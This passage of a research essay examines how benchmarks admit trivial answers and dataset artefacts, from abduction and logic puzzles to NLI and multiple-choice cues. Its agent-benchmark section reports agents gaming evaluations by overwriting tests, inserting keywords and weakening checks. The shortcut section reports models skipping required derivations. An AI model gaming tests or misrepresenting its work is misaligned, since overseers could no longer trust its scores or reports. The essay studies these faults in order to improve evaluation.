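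Their first example uses abstract symbols, but a story makes it easier to follow. The query is that John owes James money, and there are three rules:

- X owes Y money if X bought goods from Y and Y sells on credit.
- X owes Y money if X borrowed from Y.
- If X borrowed from Y, they have a loan agreement.

The user forbids any assumption about who owes whom money, and adds that there are no loan agreements.

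| Assumptions | Number | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| John owes James money | 1 | forbidden |
| John borrowed from James | 1 | implies a loan agreement, so inconsistent |
| John bought goods from James, and James sells on credit | 2 | accepted |

The accepted explanation is the longest of the three. Without the ban, the solver could just as well have given the query itself as the explanation.

The ban covers debts between any two people, which is broader than necessary to block the restatement. A ban this broad can exclude good explanations when a predicate is true of one individual partly because it is true of another, as when John is infected because he met someone else who was. Mahajan and colleagues include a problem with this structure but forbid only the statement about John, so the solver may assume that the predicate is true of another individual.

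ABD does not have this option. Under T1, the ban on Q excludes "x has an R-arrow to an object without Q", even though this could be a real pattern among the violators. But a rule that forbade only Q(x) would be easy to evade in a language with equality, because ∃y (y = x ∧ ¬Q(y)) means the same as ¬Q(x).

### Computing an explanation by forgetting

The ban can also be part of the method that produces the explanation. *ABox Abduction via Forgetting in ALC (Long Version)* (Del-Pinto and Schmidt, 2018) applies an operation called forgetting to ontologies, which are collections of statements about categories and their members. Forgetting rewrites a collection without a chosen symbol and keeps everything it implies that can be stated with the remaining symbols.

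Del-Pinto and Schmidt look for the explanation that assumes the least, so a ban is essential. They point out that unless the user forgets at least one symbol from the observation, the result is the observation itself. Their method relies on the fact that the background and a hypothesis together imply an observation exactly when the background and the denial of the observation together imply the denial of the hypothesis. It has three steps:

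1. Add the denial of the observation to the background, and forget the forbidden symbols.
2. Drop every statement that already follows from the background and the other statements.
3. Negate what is left.

One of their examples has this form: all penguins are birds, all birds have feathers, and we observe that Tweety has feathers. The forbidden symbol is "has feathers". Step 1 adds "Tweety does not have feathers", which implies that Tweety is not a bird, since all birds have feathers. Forgetting "has feathers" then leaves two statements, "all penguins are birds" and "Tweety is not a bird". Step 2 drops the first because it was already in the background, and step 3 negates the second to give the explanation "Tweety is a bird".

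"Tweety is a penguin" would also explain the feathers, but the method rejects this explanation because it assumes more than necessary. If the user forbids "bird" as well, "Tweety is a penguin" becomes the answer. So the choice of forbidden symbols determines how far back the explanation goes. When several independent explanations exist, the method removes any that are impossible or add nothing to the others, then joins the rest with "or".

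The method can forget categories but not relations, so if the observation is that someone has a child who is a doctor, the user can forbid "doctor" but not "has a child". ABD's lists for T5 and T7 similarly forbid Q but leave the relation in the conclusion available.

Forgetting also shows what ABD's ban achieves by itself. Under T1, the violation formula picks out the objects that satisfy the antecedent and lack Q. Forgetting Q leaves the antecedent rule, "x satisfies the antecedent". Of the rules without Q that are valid on every possible world, this one exempts the fewest objects. For any object that satisfies the antecedent, some world has the same P-, R- and S-facts but does not give that object Q, so a rule that fails to exempt the object is invalid there.

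The same reasoning gives the antecedent rule under T2, T3, T4 and T6. Under T5 and T7 it gives the narrower rules described earlier, which also require an S-arrow or an R-arrow. To do better than these rules, a model has to use regularities in the particular worlds of the problem.

### Missing facts in templated English

Language-model benchmarks include the same task in simple English. *ProofWriter* (Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark, 2020) gave a model some facts and rules, and a statement that did not follow from them. The model had to list every fact that would make the statement provable if added by itself.

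In one example the statement is "Dave is rough". The facts are that Anne is white, Charlie is young, Dave is round and Erin is quiet. The rules, leaving out one repetition, are:

- Rough and young people are blue.
- Rough and white people are smart.
- Smart people are rough.
- White people are smart.
- Young people are smart.

The expected answer is "Dave is young" and "Dave is smart". If Dave is young, he is smart and therefore rough. "Dave is white" should also count, because the example includes a rule that white people are smart, but the printed answer omits it. A model that listed all three facts would have lost points for a correct answer.

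"Dave is rough" would complete the proof too, but Tafjord and colleagues define the task to exclude it. They first wrote each problem in a small formal language and tested every possible fact with a theorem prover to see whether adding it would prove the statement. They then used templates to turn the results into English. The formal language has only one way to write "Dave is rough", so they need to leave out only one fact.

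Because restatements are excluded, the right answer is "None" when no other single fact would help. That seems to apply to 2,155 of the 7,067 questions in one test set, or about 30 percent. If restatements counted, each of those questions would have an answer other than "None", and a model could solve any question by copying it.

Requiring a fact also blocks another kind of restatement. Since Dave is round, the rule "if Dave is round, then Dave is rough" would complete the proof, but it explains no more than the statement "Dave is rough" does. ProofWriter accepts facts but not rules, so this answer doesn't count.

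One could instead judge an explanation by what else it predicts. Salimi and colleagues' survey lists predictive power, along with simplicity and coherence, among the qualities people use to choose between explanations. "Dave is young" implies that Dave is smart and blue as well as rough, and those predictions could be checked, while "Dave is rough" implies nothing else. But "Dave is smart" implies only that Dave is rough, so a test that required further predictions would reject one of the expected answers.

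### Free text and the problem of paraphrase

The restatement is much harder to exclude when answers are in unrestricted English. In *Natural Language Deduction with Incomplete Information*, Sprague, Bostrom and colleagues (2022) removed one premise from a written proof and asked a system to recover it and complete the proof. In one of their examples, taking your neighbour's property without permission is stealing, and stealing is wrong, so taking it is wrong. The system might receive the first premise and the conclusion, and would have to supply "stealing is wrong".

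A system could prove a conclusion by assuming it. Sprague and colleagues call such a proof vacuous but see no easy way to rule it out, because nobody has a clear principle for what counts as a basic premise. Premises in their data range from a definition of "revolving around" to a long sentence about photosynthesis.

Their system tests each suggested premise by checking whether the conclusion follows from it and the known premise. This removes irrelevant suggestions, but a restated conclusion should pass easily. Another filter removes sentences copied directly from the input, but not rewordings. The final score therefore depends on whether the system finds the removed premise, which is judged by shared words and by a model that estimates whether one sentence implies another. People also rate whether the proofs are valid.

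Banning words would not solve the problem. If "wrong" is forbidden, a system can write "not right" or "unacceptable", and if those are forbidden too, it can write that a decent person wouldn't do it. The ban would also exclude the correct answer, "stealing is wrong", because it shares the word "wrong" with the conclusion.

A ban works in ABD because the truth of a formula without Q cannot depend on which objects have Q. Formal languages can also have synonyms, but only if the background makes them equivalent. If an ontology states that all doctors are physicians and all physicians are doctors, then forgetting "doctor" turns "Ann is a doctor" into "Ann is a physician". The designer can find that equivalence in the ontology and forbid both words, but there is no complete list of equivalences for English.

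One could test meaning instead of wording by checking whether the proposed premise implies the conclusion without the other premises. "Stealing is wrong" does not, because one also has to know that taking the property is stealing. A restatement of the conclusion does, however it is worded, so a reliable judge of implication would catch it. But the conditional "if taking your neighbour's property is stealing, then it is wrong" would pass the test, because it implies the conclusion only with the other premise. This conditional is the weakest assumption that completes the proof, and it just puts the original question in the form of a statement.

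### Repeated observations in InAbHyD

In *Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?*, Sun and Saparov (2025) accept restatements as valid but score them low for quality. Their benchmark, InAbHyD, describes made-up categories and asks a model for hypotheses that explain a set of observations. In the simplest case, Amy, Pamela and Jerry are all "dalpists" and all "rainy", and the best hypothesis is that dalpists are rainy.

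A model could also answer that Amy is rainy, Pamela is rainy and Jerry is rainy. This explains every observation, so it passes the benchmark's weaker measure of accuracy. It fails the stronger measure, which requires the reference hypotheses. A third measure, quality, compares how much work the hypotheses do:

quality = average uses per proposed hypothesis / average uses per reference hypothesis

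A use is one appearance in the proofs of the observations. An answer that does not explain all the observations scores zero. "Dalpists are rainy" appears in three proofs, so the reference average is 3. Each restated observation appears only in its own proof, so their average is 1 and the quality is 1/3.

The penalty depends on how many observations each reference hypothesis explains. If "dalpists are rainy" explained only the observation about Amy, "Amy is rainy" would also have a quality of 1. InAbHyD avoids this by generating about three observations for each hypothesis.

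Sun and Saparov found that models sometimes repeat observations. In one problem, the reference hypothesis was that every "gwompant" is a borpin, but a model answered "Shirley is a borpin", which was one of the observations. On the hardest problems, which hide several facts and rules at once, all models explained every observation at least 20 percent of the time but rarely found the reference hypotheses. That difference does not measure how often they restated observations, since they also proposed unnecessary rules.

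### Reference answers in the tasks of 2026

Two projects from 2026 rely on comparison with a reference answer. *CEDAR-GRPO* (Salimi, Parnian and colleagues, 2026) trained small models on several abductive tasks, including AbductionRules. The prompt for that task asks for one additional fact that would let the model prove or disprove a query. It forbids answers that are rules, but not answers that repeat the query. It also asks for a "direct, minimal explanation", a description that fits the query itself. Another line asks for a fact that works with the existing rules, which discourages repetition without forbidding it.

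The ban is therefore applied through the scoring, where a restated query doesn't match the reference and earns no credit for correctness. But correctness is a third of the reward. The other two thirds depend on the model's written reasoning, which another model judges for how much of the evidence it covers and whether it argues from evidence to explanation. A response that reasoned well and then restated the query could in principle earn up to two thirds of the reward.

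*AbductionBench* (Salimi, Doagoye Tehrani and colleagues, 2026) combines 27 existing datasets. ProofWriter answers are marked by exact match, while a language model checks most free-text explanations against a reference. One of the datasets uses the proofs from Sprague and colleagues' work, and the tested models averaged 79 percent on it. A restated conclusion differs from the removed premise, but a lenient judge might accept it because the two often share words and a topic, so the score depends on how strict the judge is.

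AbductionBench also includes multiple-choice tasks, where a model picks from a list of explanations. If the list contains no restatement, the model can't give one. However, the task no longer tests whether a model can think of an explanation by itself.

### When a good answer needs the words of the question

In mathematics, the same problem appears in "find all" questions, such as one asking for all whole numbers whose square is even. "The numbers whose square is even" is correct, and a proof checker would accept it immediately because it restates the condition. The questioner wants the answer "the even numbers". Forbidding the word "even" would exclude that answer, while forbidding "square" would still allow "the numbers that give an even result when multiplied by themselves".

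For some questions, a designer can instead restrict the form of the answer. If the question asks for all numbers x with x² = 5x, the designer can require a list of numerals, so that "0 and 5" passes and "all x with x² = 5x" does not. This works only if the list is finite.

Programs leave more room for a ban. If the task is to compute 5x, the program "5 times x" just repeats the task. If the designer forbids multiplication but allows addition, the program can still be x + x + x + x + x. The ban works because the remaining operations are enough for a good answer. By contrast, "the even numbers" has no equally natural wording that avoids the idea of evenness.

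### Comparing the remedies

Forbidding symbols is the only one of these remedies that a program can check with certainty without knowing a good answer in advance. The restriction requires a formal language and enough remaining vocabulary to express a good explanation. The ABD generator ensures that the vocabulary is sufficient by building each problem from a planted rule that uses only allowed predicates. In Mary's story this is not guaranteed, because nobody designed its rules around a list of abducibles.

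Costs rule out fewer answers than the restriction does and can rank those that remain, but the ranking depends on what the designer chooses to count. Sun and Saparov checked their measure of quality by asking three people to choose the best of three hypotheses for each of 100 questions. The measure agreed with the majority 79 percent of the time, compared with 51 percent for a simple rule based on length and 33 percent expected by chance. This suggests that brevity accounts for only part of what people look for in an explanation.

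Comparing answers with a reference answer excludes restatements in any wording, as long as the judge can tell a restatement from the reference answer. It also excludes good explanations the designer did not think of. This is a serious drawback for abduction, where several explanations are often equally good. ABD avoids this problem by accepting any valid rule.

Human reviewers can recognise paraphrases that no list of forbidden words would catch, and they can accept unexpected explanations. But they are slow and expensive for a benchmark that can generate unlimited problems, and their ratings depend on what they are asked. A proof can be valid even if it assumes its own conclusion, so a reviewer who rates only whether each step follows has no reason to mark it down. The instructions have to include a separate question about whether the explanation adds anything to the observation.

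## Dataset artefacts that let models pass tests without the tested ability

A negated conclusion passes on any problem because the checker accepts answers of that form. Other tests mark answers correctly, but their data contain a dataset artefact, a cue that happens to predict the right answer. For example, if most of the false statements in a test contain the word "not", a model can do well by looking for "not". Restricting the form of answers doesn't prevent this, because a model that follows the cue gives the same answer as one that solves the problem.

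### Guessing the label from half of the question

The best-known artefacts come from natural language inference, the task of deciding how two sentences relate. Given one sentence, the premise, a second sentence, the hypothesis, may be definitely true (entailment), possibly true (neutral) or definitely false (contradiction). For SNLI, a dataset of about 570,000 such pairs, paid online workers read a photo caption as the premise and wrote one hypothesis for each label. Their instructions gave the premise "Two dogs are running through a field" and three sample hypotheses:

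- Entailment: "There are animals outdoors."
- Neutral: "Some puppies are running to catch a stick."
- Contradiction: "The pets are sitting on a couch."

A model that never receives the premise should do little better than one that always gives the most common label, which scores 34.3 percent. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone, and it labelled 67.0 percent of them correctly. A classifier that used cues to label half of the hypotheses correctly and guessed on the rest would score about the same.

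The cues came from the workers' habits. Words such as "nobody", "no" and "never" signalled contradiction, since adding a negation is a quick way to contradict a caption. So did "sleeping", which contradicts almost any activity, and "cat", probably because many of the photos show dogs. "Animal" and "outdoors" signalled entailment, as in the sample answer. Length was also a cue, because half of the hypotheses with at least 12 words were neutral.

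Gururangan and colleagues then tested three published models that received both sentences. The best one scored 93.4 percent on the pairs that the hypothesis-only classifier had labelled correctly and 72.7 percent on the others. They concluded that the models relied heavily on artefacts. Pairs without an obvious cue may also be harder for other reasons, though.

In the same year, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, ran a similar test on ten datasets.

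| Dataset | Sentence pairs | Hypothesis only | Always the commonest label |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 550,000 | 69.0% | 34.3% |
| MultiNLI | 425,000 | 55.5% | 35.5% |
| SPR | 150,000 | 86.6% | 65.4% |
| FN+ | 150,000 | 61.1% | 57.5% |
| JOCI | 30,000 | 62.6% | 57.3% |
| SciTail | 25,000 | 66.6% | 60.0% |
| SICK | 10,000 | 56.9% | 56.9% |
| MPE | 10,000 | 42.4% | 42.4% |
| ADD-1 | 5,000 | 85.3% | 85.3% |
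| DPR | 3,400 | 50.0% | 50.0% |

On SPR, the classifier beat the best published result for models that had both sentences. The only datasets on which it gained nothing were the four smallest, so it may have had too few examples to learn their cues.

Such data also contains cues when language models write it. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports that classifiers trained on one model's hypotheses did much better on other models' hypotheses than on SNLI, which suggests that the models leave similar cues. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) reports that "not", "nobody", "no" and "never" were still the top cues for contradiction in SNLI.

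### Arguments and the word "not"

In the Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task, a model receives a claim and a reason and must choose which of two statements, called warrants, connects them. In one item, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason is that people can choose not to use it. The correct warrant is that other search engines do not redirect to Google, and the wrong one is that they all do.

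Google's 2018 language model BERT scored 77 percent in its best run, three points below the average for untrained people. Niven and Kao (2019), in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, found this suspicious because the task requires knowledge about the world that nobody had supplied. They trained BERT on the warrants alone, without the arguments, and its best run still scored 71 percent.

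The strongest cue was "not". In 64 percent of all items, only one of the two warrants contains "not", and in 61 percent of those items that warrant is correct. A model that picked the warrant with "not" in those items and guessed on the rest would score 57 percent. On the test items, the cue is weaker and the same strategy would score only about 52 percent, so "not" cannot explain BERT's result by itself. Niven and Kao found other cues in common words such as "is" and "do". BERT depended less on "not" than simpler models did and probably combined many weak cues.

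Each wrong warrant in the task supports the opposite claim, so Niven and Kao added a copy of every item with the claim negated and the other warrant correct. A model that uses only the warrants gives the same answer to both copies, so it gets exactly one right. BERT's best score fell to 53 percent and its average to 50.

Mirroring the items did not remove every cue. When Niven and Kao also trained BERT on mirrored items, it scored above chance by using combinations of words in the claim and the warrant. *The Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task* (2017), which introduced the test, had reported that simpler models learned nothing when the training data included opposite claims. It concluded too confidently that looking at words and phrases could not solve the task, since a stronger model came close to human scores that way on the original data.

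### Why balancing one statistic leaves others

Cues also occur in computer-generated problems. In *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) generated logic puzzles that give facts and rules about a person. The task is to decide whether another statement follows from them. For example, if Alice is kind and calm, and kind and calm people are happy, then "Alice is happy" follows. The adjectives have no meaning in these puzzles, so a model cannot use knowledge about people to solve them.

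The number of rules still predicts the answer. Adding a rule can make an unprovable statement provable but never the reverse, so statements tend to be provable more often in puzzles with more rules. In one dataset, the statement was provable in 49.9 percent of puzzles with 38 rules and in 92.7 percent of those with 80.

Zhang and colleagues generated puzzles in two ways. In the first, they picked facts and rules at random and then worked out what follows from them. In the second, they chose which statements should be true and then picked facts and rules to match. BERT, trained on puzzles from the first method, solved 95.5 percent of new six-step puzzles made the same way, but only 57.3 percent of those made by the second. Zhang and colleagues had also constructed parameters for BERT by hand that solve every puzzle, so the failure was not due to a lack of capacity.

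They then discarded puzzles until provable and unprovable statements were equally common at each number of rules up to 80. A model trained on the balanced set scored 68.1 percent on the second method's six-step puzzles, an improvement of almost 11 points but still far from reliable.

Balancing one statistic leaves others that can predict the answer, because they carry separate information. Suppose every puzzle has 60 rules and half of the statements are provable. A rule with one condition is easier to trigger than a rule with three, so puzzles with provable statements will tend to have shorter rules, and rule length will still predict the answer. If the designer also balances rule length, the number of facts may predict it.

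Balancing several statistics together quickly becomes expensive. If a share p of the puzzles with some feature are provable, and p is above one half, the unprovable ones are in short supply. To keep the same number of puzzles with equal shares, the generator must produce

k = 0.5 / (1 − p)

times as many as it keeps. Zhang and colleagues give this example, in which each row adds a condition:

| Puzzles with | Share provable | Times as many puzzles needed |
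|---|---|---|
| 15 facts | 90.8% | 5.5 |
| and an average rule length of 2.65 to 2.75 | 97.5% | 20.0 |
| and 58 rules | 99.1% | 55.6 |

A designer can't balance every statistic, because whether the statement follows is itself a statistic that a program can compute from the text. The designer therefore has to decide which computations count as reasoning and which count as shortcuts.

Newer generators deal with named cues one at a time. *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026) describes a generator that makes a statement unprovable by corrupting a randomly chosen step of its proof, so the position of the fault gives no clue to the answer. *Bad Genius* (2026) goes further, in a test where an agent searches for relevant documents. Each relevant document shares its combination of five features, such as file name and search rank, with five irrelevant documents, so even combinations of those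 features do not help the agent find it. Other features remain uncontrolled. *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) reduces several correlations in Zhang and colleagues' data, but notes that a model may still exploit more complex ones.

### Multiple-choice questions without the question

In multiple-choice tests, the options alone can give away the answer. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model to pick the right option without being given the question. They tested it on questions they had not used for training.

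| Benchmark | Score from the options alone | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| GoldenSwag | 93% | 25% |
| TruthfulQA v2 | 83% | 50% |
| MMMU-Pro | 51% | 10% |
| MMLU-Pro | 41% | 10% |
| MMLU | 39% | 25% |
| SuperGPQA | 34% | 10% |

Two of these benchmarks were attempts to improve older ones. The score without the question was slightly higher on MMLU-Pro than on MMLU, even though MMLU-Pro has ten options per question instead of four, which should make guessing harder. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the additional wrong options. GoldenSwag is a subset of HellaSwag on which prompted models do worse without the question. The trained classifier still scored higher on GoldenSwag than on HellaSwag, where it reached 87 percent. Like ABD's generator, which tests a list of known shortcuts, selecting questions this way protected only against the methods the designers had tried.

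These scores show how much information the options contain, not how models usually answer. The same small model scored only 23 percent on MMLU-Pro when Chandak and colleagues prompted it with the options without training it on them.

Chandak and colleagues propose removing the answer options. The tested model writes its own answer, and another model checks whether it matches the reference. On a set of mathematics problems, they measured how well each method agreed with exact marking, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Multiple choice scored 0.26 and a small matching model scored 0.97. The matching method needs questions with one specific answer.

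Questions about images have a similar weakness. *MIRAGE* (2026) tested four leading models on six benchmarks with the images removed. The models were not told that anything was missing, and they kept 70 to 80 percent of their usual accuracy on average.

### Agents that do nothing

Tests for AI agents can also have trivial answers. In τ-bench, an agent handles customers' requests and should refuse some of them, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. The test counts such a task as solved if the database is unchanged at the end. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, found that an agent that returned empty responses passed 38 percent of the airline tasks, compared with 35 percent for an agent built on GPT-4o.

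A designer could pair each impossible request with a nearly identical possible one, such as a change to a refundable ticket, and give credit only if the agent handles both correctly. An agent that refuses every request would then score zero. Forbidding empty responses would not help, because the agent could refuse politely.

Zhu and colleagues examined ten agent benchmarks. In seven, an agent could pass some tasks without the intended ability or fail them despite having it. Seven of the ten had faults in their marking. SWE-Lancer kept its software tests in a password-protected archive, but an agent could overwrite them without the password and score 100 percent. CVE-Bench, a test of hacking skills, counted the command SLEEP in a database log as evidence of one kind of attack. An agent could pass by putting the word anywhere in a query, which inflated scores by 32.5 percentage points. In OSWorld,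 changes to real websites had broken some tasks, which made one agent's score on the browser tasks 28 points too low.

Such faults were still common in 2026. Buntz (2026), in *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks*, reported on an agent that scored 100 percent on six agent benchmarks without solving any task. This shows that agents can exploit benchmarks, but not how often they do so in ordinary use. In an audit reported in *TensorBench* (2026), two AI judges checked 1,393 runs on programming tasks for empty changes, weakened tests and new tests that could not fail. For five of the seven agents, they found such behaviour in at most 1.5 percent of the runs they could judge. It was more common in the other two, which used Qwen3 and Gemini 3.1, and *TensorBench* treats their pass rates as loose upper limits.

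### Right answers by the wrong method

In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) looked for shortcuts in models' written solutions to science and mathematics problems. They count a correct answer as a shortcut if the model replaced an essential step by guessing, searching or recalling a formula it should have derived. A model may cite an established theorem, but it may not simply assert the formula that the problem asks it to derive. Eleven models wrote 3,528 solutions to hard problems, and a panel of AI judges examined them without seeing the reference answers.

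The judges found shortcuts in 2.2 percent of solutions to easy textbook problems, 28.3 percent of those to competition problems and 37.4 percent of those to Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult expert questions. Among correct answers to the hard problems, the share with shortcuts ranged from 8.2 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 44.1 percent for GPT-4.1, an older model.

Ren and colleagues call these figures lower bounds because the judges missed 39 percent of the shortcuts that human experts identified in a sample, and wrongly flagged only 17 percent of the sound solutions. But the low figures for the best models could be either too low or too high. With those error rates, the judges would undercount only if shortcuts made up more than about 30 percent of solutions. Below that level, false alarms would outnumber misses. The false-alarm rate may be lower in practice, because the sample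 deliberately included many suspicious solutions and the judges flagged very few of the easy ones.

Ren and colleagues also tried forbidding the shortcuts. They told three strong models to derive their answers properly and let them decline problems. Under the strictest version of these instructions, accuracy fell from 41.5 to 33.3 percent, and the models declined 22.5 percent of the problems. The share of answers that were correct and free of shortcuts fell from 34.7 to 31.3 percent. So about five of the eight lost points came from shortcuts, and the other three came from solutions of the kind the judges counted as free of shortcuts. Unlike a ban on predicates, this ban depends on the model following the instructions and on judges who make mistakes.

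### How to detect a shortcut

A partial-input baseline is a model that receives only part of each question, such as the hypothesis or the answer options. If it scores well, that part must contain information about the answer. The data may still contain cues when it scores poorly, because a cue can depend on a combination of parts. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (2019) gives an example from SNLI. The hypothesis that a boy is crying appears with different labels, but in several training examples where the premise mentions a camera, the label is contradiction. A model needs both sentences to use this cue.

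A high score can also come from luck, especially when researchers combine the results of several models. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) reports that, for 2,190 of 4,751 image questions, at least one of five models answered correctly without the image. But five models guessing independently would produce at least one correct answer on about 97 percent of yes/no questions and 76 percent of questions with four options.

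Repeated attempts help to separate lucky guesses from answers based on cues. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) describes a test in which GPT-6 Astra tried 522 visual tasks three times each without the images or videos. It passed 67 tasks at least once but only 4 all three times. If it had a 50% chance of passing 77 of the tasks on each attempt and no chance on the rest, it would pass about 67 at least once and about 10 all three times, so the result gives little evidence of a stable cue. The wording of one question did reveal the answer, since it asked what had recently created a muddy channel that rescue workers were clearing.

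A second method is to submit a trivial answer to every problem, as Zhu and colleagues did with empty responses. In ABD, the trivial answer would be the antecedent rule. For generated problems, a designer can also train a simple classifier on surface counts. *PetriBench* (2026) used counts of the parts of each puzzle and concluded that they were not enough to recover the answers. These baselines are easy to run, but they test only for shortcuts the designer thinks of.

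Neither method shows what a model does when it sees the full question. As *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) points out, a model trained on part of the input is a different model from one trained on all of it. To study the model that sees everything, researchers edit a question slightly so that the answer reverses but the cue stays in place. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, edited 600 examples this way, half of them from SNLI. In one, the hypothesis is that a girl is riding her ox in a desert. In the original premise she is walking the ox in a green field, and in the edited premise she is on its back in the Sahara, so the label changes from contradiction to entailment.

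RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, was trained on the unedited SNLI data and labelled about 73 percent of the edited examples correctly. A simple classifier that counts words and short phrases scored 16 percent. RoBERTa had therefore learned to use the premise, even though the cues would often have been enough. Its accuracy was still below the 91 percent it scored on ordinary SNLI examples, and it fell to 42 percent when an edit turned a neutral hypothesis into an entailment.

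Changed questions need checking too, since an edit can introduce a new cue or fail to change the answer. *Auditing the Audit* (2026) documents five ways such tests can go wrong unnoticed, including a fault introduced while fixing another.

### When forbidding vocabulary helps

Forbidding vocabulary works in ABD because a model needs certain known symbols to write the negated conclusion. In natural language inference, the model answers with one of three labels, so there is no vocabulary to restrict. A model can reach the answer "contradiction" by comparing the sentences or by noticing the word "nobody", and the label is the same in both cases.

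Forbidding "no" and "not" in the hypotheses would remove those cues, but workers would still write others, such as "sleeping" and "cat", and the dataset would no longer test whether models understand negation. Gururangan and colleagues observed that if only the contradictions containing "no" were deleted, most of the remaining hypotheses with that word would be neutral or entailed, so "no" would predict that a hypothesis is not a contradiction. They suggested balancing such words across the labels instead, and Niven and Kao's mirrored items do this.

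A restriction on answers can fail to block a shortcut even when the shortcut is a trivial answer. In τ-bench, an agent that does nothing uses no words, so forbidding certain words would not exclude it, and doing nothing is the right response to some requests.

### When using a regularity is legitimate

Some researchers object that a model's success when given only part of a question is not always a fault. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, gave twelve models only the answer options. All scored well above chance, and GPT-5 reached 55.7 percent on a set of school science questions. The researchers then read 180 of the explanations that three models wrote while choosing.

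In some explanations, the models relied on superficial features, for example choosing 1.5 because it looked like the "messiest" number. More often, they recalled facts, ruled out false options or tried to work out the missing question. When a model guessed the question and answered correctly, its guess matched the original in 83 percent of cases, compared with 9 percent when it answered incorrectly. Reconstructing a question from its possible answers is a form of abduction and requires knowledge of the subject.

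A model's written explanation may not reflect how it chose its answer, so changing the answer options is a firmer test. One of Balepur and colleagues' questions was what would best demonstrate a chemical reaction that gives off heat. Given only the options, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly chose the car engine because the other options belonged in a kitchen. When Balepur and colleagues replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model wrongly chose a glass bottle.

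Even when a guess is well informed, the score may not support the conclusion people draw from it. Someone who can reconstruct a question from four options may be unable to answer it without them, and users seldom supply options. Poliak and colleagues make a similar distinction for inference data. One hypothesis in SPR is that a judge was aware of a dismissal, which is probably true of most judges. They accept that such world knowledge may be part of understanding language, but guessing correctly from it does not show that a model can tell whether the premise supports the hypothesis.

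For Zhang and colleagues, whether a model should rely on a feature depends on the task. The word "happy" is real evidence that a review is favourable, so a model should learn to use it. But the number of rules in a logic puzzle is never a reason why a statement follows, however well it predicts the answer.

One of Ren and colleagues' examples is harder to classify. A model had to find the six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. It took the sixth root, tested the odd numbers nearby and multiplied sequences of primes until one gave the right product. Ren and colleagues call this a shortcut because it replaces the intended derivation. But every whole number has only one prime factorisation, so the final multiplication proves that the answer is correct and the only one. If the problem is meant to test a different method, it has to forbid searching explicitly, just as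 ABD lists the predicates that an answer may not use.
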